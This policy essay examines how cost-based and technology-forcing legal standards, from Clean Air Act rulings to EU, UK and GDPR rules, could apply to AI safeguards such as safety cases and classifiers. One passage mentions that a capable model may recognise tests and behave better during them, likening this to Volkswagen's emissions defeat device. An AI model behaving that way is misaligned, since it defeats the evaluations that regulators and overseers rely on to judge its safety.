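The authority examines the catalytic unit first and rejects it at $15,000 per ton. It accepts chemical injection at $5,000 per ton, so the permit limits the plant to 400 tons a year. Two years later, a better catalyst cuts the annual cost of the catalytic unit to $7.2 million, or $8,000 per ton. The next applicant with an identical plant has to install the unit or match its performance, and the limit falls to 100 tons a year, although nobody has amended the statute or issued a new regulation.

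Besides average cost, an authority can consider incremental cost, the extra money spent for each extra ton removed compared with the next best option. After the price cut, the catalytic unit costs $4.2 million more than chemical injection and removes 300 more tons, which is $14,000 per extra ton. The authority would still reject the unit if it applied its $10,000 cutoff to this figure. If the cost of chemical injection then fell to $1.8 million, the incremental cost of the catalytic unit would rise to $18,000 per ton even though its own price hadn't changed. A cheaper second-best safeguard can therefore make the best one harder to require. EPA's draft manual warns against relying on incremental cost alone, partly because it can make a reasonable control look too expensive.

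The example assumes an authority that follows the procedure faithfully, but some authorities have wanted to please a local employer instead. *Federal Oversight Versus State Discretion* (Donahue, 2011) discusses a mine in northwest Alaska where the state had approved a new generator with a control that removed about 30% of its nitrogen oxides. Another control removed 90%, and the state had no financial evidence that the mine couldn't afford it. EPA blocked construction, and in 2004 the Supreme Court narrowly upheld its power to do so. Good cost figures gave EPA a basis for challenging the state's decision.

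### How much proof counts as "demonstrated"

The companies in *Portland Cement* also argued that a limit can't be "adequately demonstrated" unless existing plants can already meet it. The court disagreed, reasoning that because Section 111 concerns new plants, a limit can be based on "what may fairly be projected for the regulated future". EPA may predict that technology will improve, but it can't rely on a "crystal ball", and it has less leeway to predict when a rule takes effect immediately than when companies have years to prepare.

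The cement rule still failed at first because of weak test data. EPA had relied on tests at two kilns. It reported that one of them, in Northampton, Pennsylvania, had emitted 0.20 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into it, below the legal limit of 0.30. An engineer who examined the results for one of the companies calculated about 0.40, which would have put the kiln over the limit it was used to justify. EPA hadn't responded to his calculation, so the court sent the rule back for a response. After EPA gave one, the court upheld the rule in *Portland Cement Ass'n v. Train* (1975).

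Later decisions clarified the test. *Essex Chemical Corporation v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) requires a system to be reasonably reliable and reasonably efficient without being "exorbitantly costly", a much looser limit on cost than the Hand formula. Under the same opinion, EPA must show that the system has been demonstrated, but the numerical limit need only be achievable. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the court let EPA set a stricter limit than operating plants had met over the long term, provided that substantial evidence showed the necessary improvements were feasible. *Lignite Energy Council v. EPA* (1999) allowed the agency to extrapolate from large power-station boilers to industrial ones.

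None of these cases sets a minimum number of plants. One may be enough to show that a system works, but the agency also has to explain why the rest of the industry could match it. EPA failed to do this in *National Lime Association v. EPA*, where the court sent dust limits for lime kilns back to the agency because it hadn't shown that the plants it tested were representative. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could treat one developer's classifier as demonstrated, but only with evidence that it would also work on other developers' models.

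Evidence can also come from foreign plants. The text of section 111 does not limit it to American ones, and EPA's most contested recent rule relied heavily on a Canadian plant.

### The power-plant carbon rule

In April 2024 EPA limited carbon dioxide emissions from existing coal plants and new gas plants. It based the limits on "proven and cost-effective control technologies", according to its *Supporting Information* for the rule. The main one was carbon capture, which uses a chemical solvent to remove carbon dioxide from a plant's exhaust for underground storage. According to EPA's *BSER At-A-Glance* (2024), coal plants that planned to run into 2039 or later had until January 2032 to cut their emission rate by 88.4%, the reduction EPA expected from a system that captures 90% of the carbon dioxide.

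EPA judged the cost of carbon capture in dollars per ton of pollution removed and dollars added to each megawatt-hour of electricity, two measures from its earlier rules. It relied on declining technology costs and on a federal tax credit for captured carbon, which shifted part of the power company's cost to taxpayers. A government can therefore make a safeguard affordable, for the purposes of such a rule, even if the engineering doesn't improve.

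When EPA (2025) proposed to repeal the rule under a new administration, it challenged both the cost and the evidence. The Canadian plant, Boundary Dam Unit 3 in Saskatchewan, had captured 89.7% of its carbon dioxide in a three-day test, but never more than 63% over a calendar year between 2015 and 2022. Its equipment usually treated only part of the exhaust and was sometimes out of service. Petra Nova in Texas had captured 92.4% of the carbon dioxide in the exhaust it treated over three years, but it treated only the equivalent of 240 megawatts from a 610-megawatt unit. At full load, it therefore captured only about 36% of the unit's emissions.

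*EPA's Proposed Repeal of Greenhouse Gas Emissions Standards* (2025), a letter from the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law that carbon capture specialists also signed, makes the other side's best case. The signatories replied that the plants treated only part of their exhaust by design, that suppliers offer commercial performance guarantees, and that at least 34 integrated commercial-scale capture projects were already running, mostly in other industries. They also objected to a new legal argument. The Act requires EPA to review its limits for new plants at least every eight years, and the agency had inferred that a technology needing that long to develop can't be "adequately demonstrated". The signatories argued that the courts had never set such a limit, and that the years before 2032 were for building equipment that had already been invented.

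The two sides mostly agree about what happened at these plants, but disagree about whether to judge a safeguard by how well it works on the gas that passes through it or by what it achieves for the whole plant over a year. The case law favors the Sabin Center's argument that EPA could require more than any plant had yet achieved. Still, a jump from 63% to 90% for a whole industry is a large one to base on prediction, and the record at Boundary Dam made the rule easier to attack. When the Supreme Court declined to suspend the rule in October 2024, two justices wrote that the challengers were likely to win on at least some points.

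No court decided the question. EPA finalised the repeal of most of the rule on 14 September 2026 because, it said in a fact sheet, the technology was not available at the necessary scale and pace and the costs were unreasonable (EPA, 2026). Twenty-one states and four cities sued on 1 October (Plumer, 2026, *States Sue Over Trump's Repeal of Climate Rules for Power Plants*). The repeal was due to take effect on 16 November, and the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it as of 3 November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*).

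EPA has changed its position on carbon capture several times. In 2015 it based its limits for new coal plants on partial capture. In 2019 it declined to require capture at existing plants, partly because of the expense. It required 90% capture in 2024 and withdrew that requirement in 2026. Each reversal followed a change of president, and the price of capture didn't rise and fall to match. A phrase such as "taking into account the cost" gives an agency enough discretion to reach opposite conclusions from similar figures. Cheaper capture would have made the 2024 rule easier to defend and its repeal harder to justify, but it might not have saved the rule.

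Alongside the repeal, EPA also proposed to find that it has no authority under section 111 to regulate power plants because of climate change. Under that finding, it could not require carbon capture even if the technology were free. In its 2025 proposal, EPA had instead argued that power plants' emissions don't "contribute significantly" to dangerous pollution, in part because no affordable control would reduce them much. On that reasoning, an affordable, effective control would help establish that the agency may regulate those emissions at all.

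### Europe's best available techniques

The European Union's Industrial Emissions Directive also ties permits to technology, but a committee process decides what the technology can achieve. The directive treats a technique as "available" if it is developed on a scale that allows an industry to use it "under economically and technically viable conditions", taking costs and advantages into account. The definition expressly includes techniques used or made only in other countries, as long as the operator can reasonably get access to them.

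An EU office in Seville runs the process, industry by industry. It convenes a working group of representatives from the member states, companies, environmental organisations and the European Commission, and collects performance data from operating plants. The group drafts a reference document that includes the range of emissions achieved by plants using the best techniques. A committee of member states votes on the document's conclusions, and the Commission then adopts them as law. National authorities have four years to update permits and bring existing plants into line.

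Normally a permit can't allow emissions above the range. A 2024 revision, which member states had to put into national law by July 2026, also requires authorities to aim for the strictest level within the range that the plant can achieve. An authority may grant an exception if a plant's location or technical characteristics would make the cost disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The group therefore considers cost for the whole industry when it decides what is available, and the authority can consider it again for an individual plant.

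This system also covers existing plants, unlike an American permit for a new plant. But a cheaper safeguard has little effect until the group next meets. The EU aims to revise each document within about eight years and often takes longer. It adopted its reference document for large power plants in 2006 and the replacement conclusions in 2017, and existing plants had until August 2021 to comply. A technique that became affordable in 2008 might not have become a general requirement until 2021.

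### Britain's test of gross disproportion

British workplace law does not need such a document, at least in principle. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable", and they have a similar duty to members of the public whom their work could endanger. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

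The phrase gets its meaning from an older case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the side of an underground road collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Board argued that it couldn't be expected to shore up every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and is excused only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Board had not shown this, and the miner's widow won.

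In the notation of the Hand formula, an employer may omit a precaution only if

B > k(p₀ − p₁)L, where k is greater than 1.

No statute sets the value of k. At the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the Health and Safety Executive suggested a value of up to 3 for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested 2 where the risk was low and 10 where it was high.

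The factor affects whether a developer must install the AI filter in the earlier example, which averted $400,000 of expected harm a year. Under the Hand formula, the developer could leave it out at $500,000. With a factor of 2, the threshold rises to $800,000, so the developer must install the $500,000 filter. With a factor of 10, the threshold is $4 million, so the filter was already compulsory at its original price of $2 million, and making it cheaper did not change the developer's legal duty. A strict test thus requires safeguards earlier, but leaves fewer cases in which a lower cost changes what the developer must do.

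Because the duty applies continuously, it can become stricter as soon as a safeguard becomes affordable. But inspectors rarely do the calculation from scratch. They usually compare an employer with published good practice, and ask for a fuller justification where the risks are unusual or there is no established practice. Much of the tightening therefore happens only after someone updates the guidance, although an employer can't rely on old guidance once a better precaution is plainly practicable.

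### Data security under the GDPR

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to keep personal data secure with measures "appropriate to the risk". When choosing these measures, they must consider "the state of the art", "the costs of implementation", the nature of the data processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm. The article lists encryption as an example but doesn't prescribe particular products or a fixed level of performance.

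The EU's AI Act also uses the phrase "state of the art". European guidance on IT security usually takes it to mean the best methods proven in practice, which are ahead of what most organisations do but behind the frontier of research. This is a less demanding standard than the "most advanced accessible knowledge" that manufacturers are held to when they claim the development risk defence. A new security method, however cheap, therefore normally has to be proven outside the laboratory before Article 32 can require it.

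Under this kind of rule, the low cost of a safeguard can count against a company that did not use it. In 2018, for example, attackers obtained the personal data of more than 400,000 British Airways customers. The UK Information Commissioner's Office fined the airline £20 million in 2020, and pointed out that the missing precautions, such as multi-factor authentication, would not have involved excessive cost or technical difficulty. Some were already available in the airline's operating system. No rule had listed these measures in advance, but the regulator could treat them as compulsory because they were established, cheap and suited to the risk.

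In 2023 the European Court of Justice confirmed that an organisation has to prove its security measures were appropriate, although a successful attack doesn't by itself prove they were inadequate. This burden of proof matters when only the developer knows what a safeguard costs. Under the British and European rules, a company that wants to argue a safeguard is too expensive has to produce the figures, whereas a plaintiff in an American negligence case may have to obtain them from the defendant.

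### Which rules tighten without a revision

Cost plays little or no part in some rules. The Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) that EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, which limit pollution in outdoor air. Cheaper technology makes those standards easier to meet but gives EPA no legal reason to tighten them. In areas that don't meet the standards, large new plants must achieve the "lowest achievable emission rate", which generally means matching the best result that any similar plant has achieved in practice. Proof that a technology works therefore matters much more than its price, because one plant's success can bind the next even if it was expensive.

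| Rule | Does cost count? | When better technology can tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| British workplace duty | Yes, if grossly disproportionate | Immediately |
| GDPR Article 32 | Yes | Immediately, once the measure is established |
| Best available control technology | Yes | At the next permit for a new or expanded plant |
| Clean Air Act section 111 | Yes | When EPA revises the limit |
| EU best available techniques | Yes | When the EU revises the conclusions, plus up to four years for existing plants |
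| Lowest achievable emission rate | Generally no | At the next permit after a plant achieves a better result |
| National air quality standards | No | Not through cost or technology |

The main objection to technology-based standards is that regulators revise them too slowly, so they lag behind the technology and tend to ratify what established companies already do. Reviews slip even when the law sets a deadline. The Clean Air Act calls for a review every eight years, but EPA limited nitrogen oxides from new gas turbines in 2006 and didn't propose a revision until late 2024. Such delays would be more serious for AI, because safeguards can change faster. Anthropic made its classifiers far cheaper to run in about a year, so a regulator on an eight-year cycle could easily miss several such changes.

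Established companies also supply much of the evidence, since Europe's working groups rely on data from operating plants. If every company in an industry declines to be the first to use a technique, there will be no such data, and the technique may never look "available". Companies have some reason to decline, since the first successful installation could lead to a stricter limit for all their future plants.

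Defenders of these standards can reply that the standards follow the best performers, not the average. This is a stricter test than custom in negligence law. American courts don't require a system to be in routine use, and they accept evidence from other industries, so established companies can't hold down the limit just by agreeing to do nothing. One ambitious company, a foreign plant or a supplier with equipment to sell can prove that a system works. EPA also keeps a public database of past permit decisions, so when one state has required a control, the next applicant has to show why its own case is different.

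This reply is strongest when the safeguard has at least one credible user. For the carbon rule, EPA could point to a few users with incomplete results, but its attempt to go well beyond what they had done didn't survive a change of administration. The objection largely holds for a safeguard that no one has used at scale, and a lower price helps only if it leads someone to try it.

Legislatures can avoid part of the delay by choosing a continuous duty like Britain's or the one in Article 32, but this makes it harder for organisations to know what the law requires. A power company can look up its emission limit, while an organisation subject to Article 32 may learn what was "appropriate" only when a regulator investigates a breach. Large companies can pay experts to follow the state of the art, but small ones tend to wait for published guidance, which brings back some of the delay. A legislature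 could combine a continuous duty to adopt established and affordable safeguards with a numerical minimum that officials revise on a fixed schedule.

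## The case that strict rules come first and make safeguards cheap

Most of the rules in the last section take the price of a safeguard as given and let the regulator require it once it is affordable. Supporters of technology forcing object that the price depends on what the regulator requires. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, define the strategy as mandating a standard that firms can't meet with existing technology. Firms must then develop new technology, and if the strategy works, the safeguard becomes cheap only after the law requires it.

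### Why firms may not move first

Exhaust fumes mostly harm people other than the driver, so a carmaker that cleaned them up in the 1960s would have raised its prices without attracting many buyers. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* reports that the president of the Society for Automotive Engineers acknowledged this in 1970, writing that consumers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars and that government therefore had to shape the market.

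A rule that takes effect only once an affordable device exists can discourage companies from developing one. In the 1960s California required emission controls only after a minimum number of developers had demonstrated devices that worked at a reasonable cost. Under such a rule, carmakers can postpone their own obligations by making no progress, as long as nobody else is developing a device. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls, and the case was settled. Automatability triggers, which would bring an AI rule into force only once automated tools can meet it below a stated price, rest on a similar idea to California's rule.

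AI developers face the same incentive under negligence law. Inventing the cheap filter in the earlier example would cost the developer $100,000 a year, but if the law already required the $2 million version, the invention would save the developer $1.9 million a year.

### The 90 percent cut in car emissions

At the end of 1970 Congress passed Clean Air Act amendments that Equitable Growth (2016), an American research group, describes as probably the country's most famous technology-forcing law. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburned fuel) than the law allowed for 1970 models. Lawmakers knew that the technology to do this did not yet exist, according to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, a history by the trade association for emission-control makers. So Congress included what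 one senator called a "realistic escape hatch", which let EPA suspend the limits for one year if, among other conditions, manufacturers had tried in good faith and could show that effective technology wasn't available.

Five manufacturers applied in the spring of 1972. EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had data from 500 test cars. Only one had met both limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the Act required a car to stay clean. He refused the applications anyway, predicting that the companies could succeed with catalytic converters, in which the exhaust passes over a metal that helps turn the pollutants into less harmful gases.

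The prediction multiplied a car's emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor" to estimate its emissions at 50,000. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which implied that the cars would get cleaner with age. The factor was below 1 partly because EPA assumed that owners would replace the converter once. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. For a car that emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, which is under the limit of 0.41, and the Academy's gives 0.75, which is over it.

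The manufacturers sued, and in February 1973 the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*. The court accepted that EPA could count on technology improving before production began. But the only real test data supported the companies, so EPA had to show that its prediction method was reliable, which it had not done.

The court also doubted that EPA would enforce the law. EPA could have stopped the big three from selling cars that failed the test, but the judges thought that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised", because about one American job in seven depended on the car. An EPA official had suggested refusing the suspension now and relaxing the limits later if nobody could meet them. The court objected that this would hurt whichever company had made the most progress. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford equipped its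 factories for the strict limits and the government then relaxed them to suit its slowest rival, Ford would be left selling cars that drove worse than the competition. A company that expects the limits to be relaxed therefore has a reason not to get ahead of its rivals.

Ruckelshaus made a new decision in April, reprinted in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973). All the carmakers still said catalysts weren't ready to achieve the full reduction, and they warned of production stoppages. But Ford and General Motors thought they could introduce catalysts on a limited scale. Ruckelshaus suspended the 1975 limits for a year and set weaker interim limits, with stricter interim limits for California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars.

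| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide |
|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 |
| National limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 |
| Limit under the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 |

Ruckelshaus expected the California limits to require a catalyst on every new passenger car sold there. The companies would learn to mass-produce catalysts while fitting them to only some of their cars, so a manufacturing failure wouldn't stop the whole industry.

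Manufacturers met the interim limits, and most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters. But Congress and EPA kept postponing the full reduction, and amendments in 1977 moved the deadlines to 1980 for hydrocarbons and 1981 for carbon monoxide. The industry couldn't comply in full by 1975, as it had said, but Congress was right that the problem could be solved. Cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026).

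The timing suggests that the law mattered a great deal. Progress had been slow for years, but within about two years of the Act the companies and their suppliers were testing hundreds of cars. The catalyst was already a known device, though, and the companies could not have used it widely without a second rule. Lead in petrol ruins catalysts, so EPA required suppliers to make nearly lead-free fuel generally available by July 1974. The episode is good evidence that a strict rule can bring a safeguard into mass production, but weaker evidence about price. A less famous rule is more useful on that question.

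### Vinyl chloride

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In the mid-1970s BF Goodrich, a leading producer, reported the deaths of workers who had breathed high concentrations of it (EPA 2017). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, issued an emergency standard, then a permanent one later in 1974. The permanent standard limited average exposure to 1 part per million, down from 500 before the emergency standard.

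*OSHA's 1974 vinyl chloride standard*, a case study by Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, compared the forecasts with what happened. Direct costs were only 20–25% of the prediction, and exposure fell about as much as OSHA had expected, according to the summary in Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999). Within a year of the rule, a company was selling a process that OSHA's forecast hadn't included, called "stripping", which improved PVC resin production and lowered workers' exposure.

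This is close to an ideal case for technology forcing, since a process that appeared just after the rule helped the industry achieve the planned protection at a fraction of the expected cost. But lawsuits and publicity over the deaths would have put some pressure on producers even without the standard, and nobody can observe how fast the process would have spread in that case.

### Forecast and actual costs

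The vinyl chloride rule was one of 25 in that 1999 paper. The published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules, mostly American environmental and workplace rules. It compares regulators' forecasts with later studies of the actual costs, and leaves out forecasts by industry, which has a motive to exaggerate. Regulators had overestimated the total cost of 14 rules and underestimated it for 3. Their forecasts for the other 11 were roughly accurate or impossible to classify.

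A rule's total cost can be lower than predicted even if the rule didn't make safeguards cheaper. Steelmakers spent far less than OSHA predicted on its 1976 coke oven standard, largely because many didn't fully comply. In other cases the regulator had overestimated how much pollution there was to remove. Cost per unit of pollution removed is a better measure. EPA and OSHA forecasts of that cost were often accurate, and the rest were too low about as often as they were too high. Regulators consistently overestimated unit costs only for rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits, which let firms choose how and where to cut pollution.

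Harrington and colleagues give several reasons for the overestimates, but only some support the case for forcing. Three of them have nothing to do with innovation. Regulators often soften a rule after estimating its cost. Companies complain loudly when an estimate is too low, but nobody has much reason to complain when it is too high. An agency may also publish a deliberately high figure to protect itself in court.

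Two other reasons do support the argument. Before a rule is final, a firm has little reason to work out the cheapest way to comply, so when a regulator asks about cost, its engineers may quote the price of equipment already on the market. Firms also find methods nobody expected. In 1986 no commercial process existed for making HFC-134a, a coolant that doesn't destroy the ozone layer. After governments agreed to phase out the older coolants, HFC-134a became standard in new American car air conditioners within about five years.

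Even where innovation cut costs, the rule may not have caused it. Early industry estimates put the cost of removing sulphur dioxide from power-station exhaust as high as $1,500 a ton, while permits to emit a ton later traded at about $150. The removal equipment proved more efficient and reliable than forecast, but railway deregulation, which was unrelated to the pollution rule, had also made low-sulphur coal cheaper to transport. Harrington and colleagues warn against treating lower costs as proof of technology forcing. They also point out that delay can make a forecast look less accurate than it was. If an industry wins a postponement and uses the time to find a cheaper method, the original estimate may have been about right for the original date.

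A later review, *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021), covers 28 studies of 13 major EPA rules. It describes the earlier evidence that costs were overestimated as "largely suggestive", because the samples were small and often overlapped. Only a few of the studies provide evidence on a rule's total cost. The clearest finding is that, for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those EPA had predicted. A safeguard's cost estimate may therefore be based on a method that few firms will use.

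### What today's price leaves out

So the price of a safeguard before a rule exists is high partly because there is no rule. A test that compares this price with the benefits, as many of those in the last section do, can lead a regulator to reject a rule that would have been worth its cost.

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 million a year and averts $400,000 of harm. A regulator who compares those two figures will reject it. But suppose that a rule requiring it might lead engineers to cut the cost to $250,000 after the first year. The rule would lose $600,000 in that year and, if the cost fell, gain $150,000 in each later year. Over ten years, ignoring interest, a regulator who could never withdraw the rule would need to be about 89% confident that the cost would fall. One who could withdraw it after a year would need to be only about 44% confident. (These numbers are invented.)

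A strict rule is much easier to justify if the regulator can withdraw it. But that option also brings back the problem the D.C. Circuit saw in 1973. Firms that expect the regulator to give up will invest less, which makes the cost less likely to fall.

### When forcing works

Carmakers had a target in grams per mile, which engineers could check by running a car through a standard test. Even with that test, EPA and the Academy disagreed badly about how emissions would change as the car aged. With a vaguer target, companies and regulators could have argued indefinitely over whether anyone had met it.

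The threat also has to be believable. Nobody expected the government to close down Ford and General Motors, so the escape hatch and the California limits probably mattered more than the nominal penalty. EPA could enforce a requirement for catalysts in a tenth of the market. Gerard and Lave, who compare the emission rules with car safety rules from the same period, argue more generally that how a government implements a forcing rule strongly affects the technology that follows.

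A strict rule also can't produce technology that is too far from ready. When OSHA limited lead exposure at work in 1978, it expected smelters to adopt new production methods. The only American smelter using one went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and another method was still "on the horizon" in 1995. Employers relied on hygiene and protective gear instead, and in 1994 exposure still exceeded the legal limit. Requiring immature technology can also backfire. A court partly struck down a 1970s rule on truck brakes after the new equipment proved unreliable on the road.

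### Making AI developers show safety first

The AI version of technology forcing would hold back the development or release of a model until its developer showed that it was safe enough. A developer that wanted to sell the model would then have a strong reason to find safeguards that worked and make them cheap.

A common proposal for showing this is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The developer has to state an objective, argue that the system meets it, support each step with evidence, and specify the conditions under which the argument holds. For a weak model, the developer might argue that it can't cause a catastrophe even if someone tries to use it for one. For a more capable model, the developer would have to show that the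 safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Safety cases are already common in nuclear power and aviation. They let the developer choose the method, as the rules that turned out cheaper than expected also did.

They start from the assumption that the system is unsafe, so if the evidence is unclear, the developer loses. The 1970 Act was similar, because its limits applied unless manufacturers showed they couldn't meet them. The court in *International Harvester* then shifted much of the burden to EPA by requiring the agency to defend its prediction. A court could weaken an AI law in the same way if a regulator blocked a model based on a forecast.

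Some advocates of mandatory audits want an independent body to approve the safety case before any release. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a 2026 set of proposals, is less strict. It would require large developers to have an independent evaluator review their tests and risk reports, and would let the government block or deter deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Developers wouldn't need prior approval, so the government would have to act to stop a release.

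In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and measures to pace development more generally, including government power to block risky training. He opposes a pause. The speed limit would make a company wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Amodei suggests a legal wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

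A waiting period of fixed length gives researchers time to improve safeguards, which was Amodei's aim when he first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). But it ends on the same day whether or not they succeed, so it is not technology forcing. The power to block training could give companies the incentive to improve safeguards that a waiting period lacks, if they knew what evidence would satisfy the government. Amodei also wants to keep existing liability, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Under that approach, a developer that had met the regulator's demands could still be negligent.

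OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed limits tied to adequate safeguards, which is closer to a forcing rule. If a limit stays in place until the safeguards are shown to work, a company that wants to go further has to develop them. But someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as adequate.

### Whether alignment has a tailpipe

Some AI safeguards come reasonably close to having a measurable target. A regulator could set a maximum success rate for attacks on a weapons filter, hire people to attack it, and test it again when attackers learn new tricks. Setting strict rules first could plausibly work for these safeguards much as it did for cars.

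Alignment is harder because the regulator wants to know whether a model will do what its developers intend in untested situations. One illustrative objective from Buhl and colleagues is a probability below 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That is as precise as an emission limit, but testing can't confirm it directly. A tester would need about 30 million years of observation without such an event to be 95% confident that the rate was that low, so the developer has to rely on indirect evidence and an argument connecting it to the objective. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge critics who think safety cases can give false assurance, and write that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

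A capable model may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did something similar, as the company admitted in 2015. It detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Investigators caught the company by measuring exhaust on the road. There is no equally direct way to measure a model's intentions, although researchers are trying to develop one by studying models' internal workings. A regulator could set targets for things it can measure now, such as how often a model cheats on assigned tasks, but developers might then train their models to pass those tests without making them more trustworthy elsewhere.

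People also disagree about how near a solution is. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If Lifland is right, a strict rule would amount to a ban for years. The group would accept that because it wants a pause. Amodei does not want one, so he could support a strict rule only if good safeguards came fairly soon or the regulator was willing to accept interim limits, as EPA did in 1973.

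## The case that cheap safeguards can weaken or freeze a standard

A cheaper safeguard can also leave a standard lower than it would otherwise have been, or keep it from changing. Firms may hide cheap safeguards from regulators, or promote the ones that mainly hurt their rivals. Regulators may settle for a cheap measure when a better one exists. Where nobody enforces a standard, safeguards may slow only the companies careful enough to use them.

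### Hiding a cheap safeguard

If a regulator tightens a rule whenever compliance gets cheaper, a firm that finds a cheaper method loses part of what it gains. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A firm that expects it may do less research or keep quiet about the results, much as a developer under negligence law may prefer not to invent a filter it would then have to install.

The best-known accusation of this kind is the Justice Department's 1969 suit against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. The department accused them of agreeing not to compete in developing, making or installing pollution controls, or in buying other people's patents on them. According to *Time* magazine, the government traced the delay to 1953, although it had itself encouraged the companies to work together on the problem.

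Nobody proved the charge. As the court recounts in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), a grand jury investigated for eighteen months and indicted no one. The two sides then negotiated a settlement, and the companies refused any clause admitting liability. Several states, counties and cities tried to join the case, hoping for a judgment they could use to claim triple damages, but the judge refused to let them. The faster progress on emissions after the 1970 Act doesn't prove the charge either, because it would also have happened if each company had had no reason to hurry before then.

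The settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to the *Environmental Law Reporter*. A looser version, the *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), let them file joint statements again. It still prohibited agreements to delay installing devices or to stop any company from giving regulators its own view, and it required the companies to license their older shared patents to anyone for free. The rule protecting separate views addresses concealment, because a regulator who hears only the industry's common position may never learn that one company has a cheap solution.

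In *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, Puller (2006) models the problem as a game. A regulator announces a standard, firms decide how much to invest in making compliance cheaper, the regulator sees the results and may revise the standard, and the firms then compete for customers. Puller solves the game for one firm and for two competing firms, and compares the results with a version in which the regulator cannot change the original standard.

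| Firms | Can the regulator revise the standard? | Pollution cut per unit | Innovation (index) | Share of possible benefit to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | 90% | 0.12 | 98% |
| One | Yes | 77% | 0 | 83% |
| Two | No | 98% | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two | Yes | 97% | 0.08 | 99% |

A monopolist facing a regulator who can revise the standard doesn't innovate, so the public gets a weaker rule. With two firms, the problem almost disappears, because if one doesn't innovate, the other can, which would prompt a stricter rule and leave the first with higher costs.

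So competing firms can't easily hide a cheap safeguard unless they agree to, which is what the government accused the carmakers of doing. Puller thinks joint research ventures could have the same effect as such an agreement if all the research went through them, but probably not if members stayed free to do their own. AI companies that pool their safety research could reduce the risk by leaving each member free to do its own research too.

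A pollution tax can also help, at least in Puller's model, because better technology lowers the rate the regulator should charge, which gives a firm a reason to reveal it. *Innovation Under the Threat of Stricter Environmental Standards* argues that governments can sometimes do best by threatening regulation without making it certain. A firm has less reason to hide an improvement that could prevent a rule than one that would trigger it.

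### Promoting a safeguard that burdens rivals

The competition that makes hiding difficult can also make it profitable to ask for regulation. Suppose a developer can run a filter for $100,000 a year and its only rival would have to pay $2 million. If a rule requiring the filter pushed up the rival's prices and sent the developer $300,000 of extra profit, the developer would come out $200,000 ahead by telling the regulator about it. But if the rival could copy the filter from a published paper, it would also pay $100,000, no customers would move, and the developer would be $100,000 worse off. (The numbers are invented.)

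Puller's model gives a similar result. If 80% of each firm's progress leaks to the other, neither innovates, and the standard drops from a 97% cut in pollution to 90%. If the firms' costs differ modestly, the regulator eases the rule to keep the weaker firm competitive, so the stronger firm has little reason to innovate. If the gap is larger, the stronger firm innovates heavily to bring about a rule that drives the other out of the market. If the gap is extreme, the regulator does best not to regulate. Puller warns that these results are sensitive to the formulas and numbers chosen, so they are a better guide to the direction of the incentives than to their size.

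A firm generally profits from concealing a cheap safeguard when it has no competitors, when its competitors act together with it, or when they could copy the safeguard at once. It generally profits from promoting the safeguard when it can keep its cost advantage through patents, know-how or scale, and the regulator is willing to let its rivals bear the burden.

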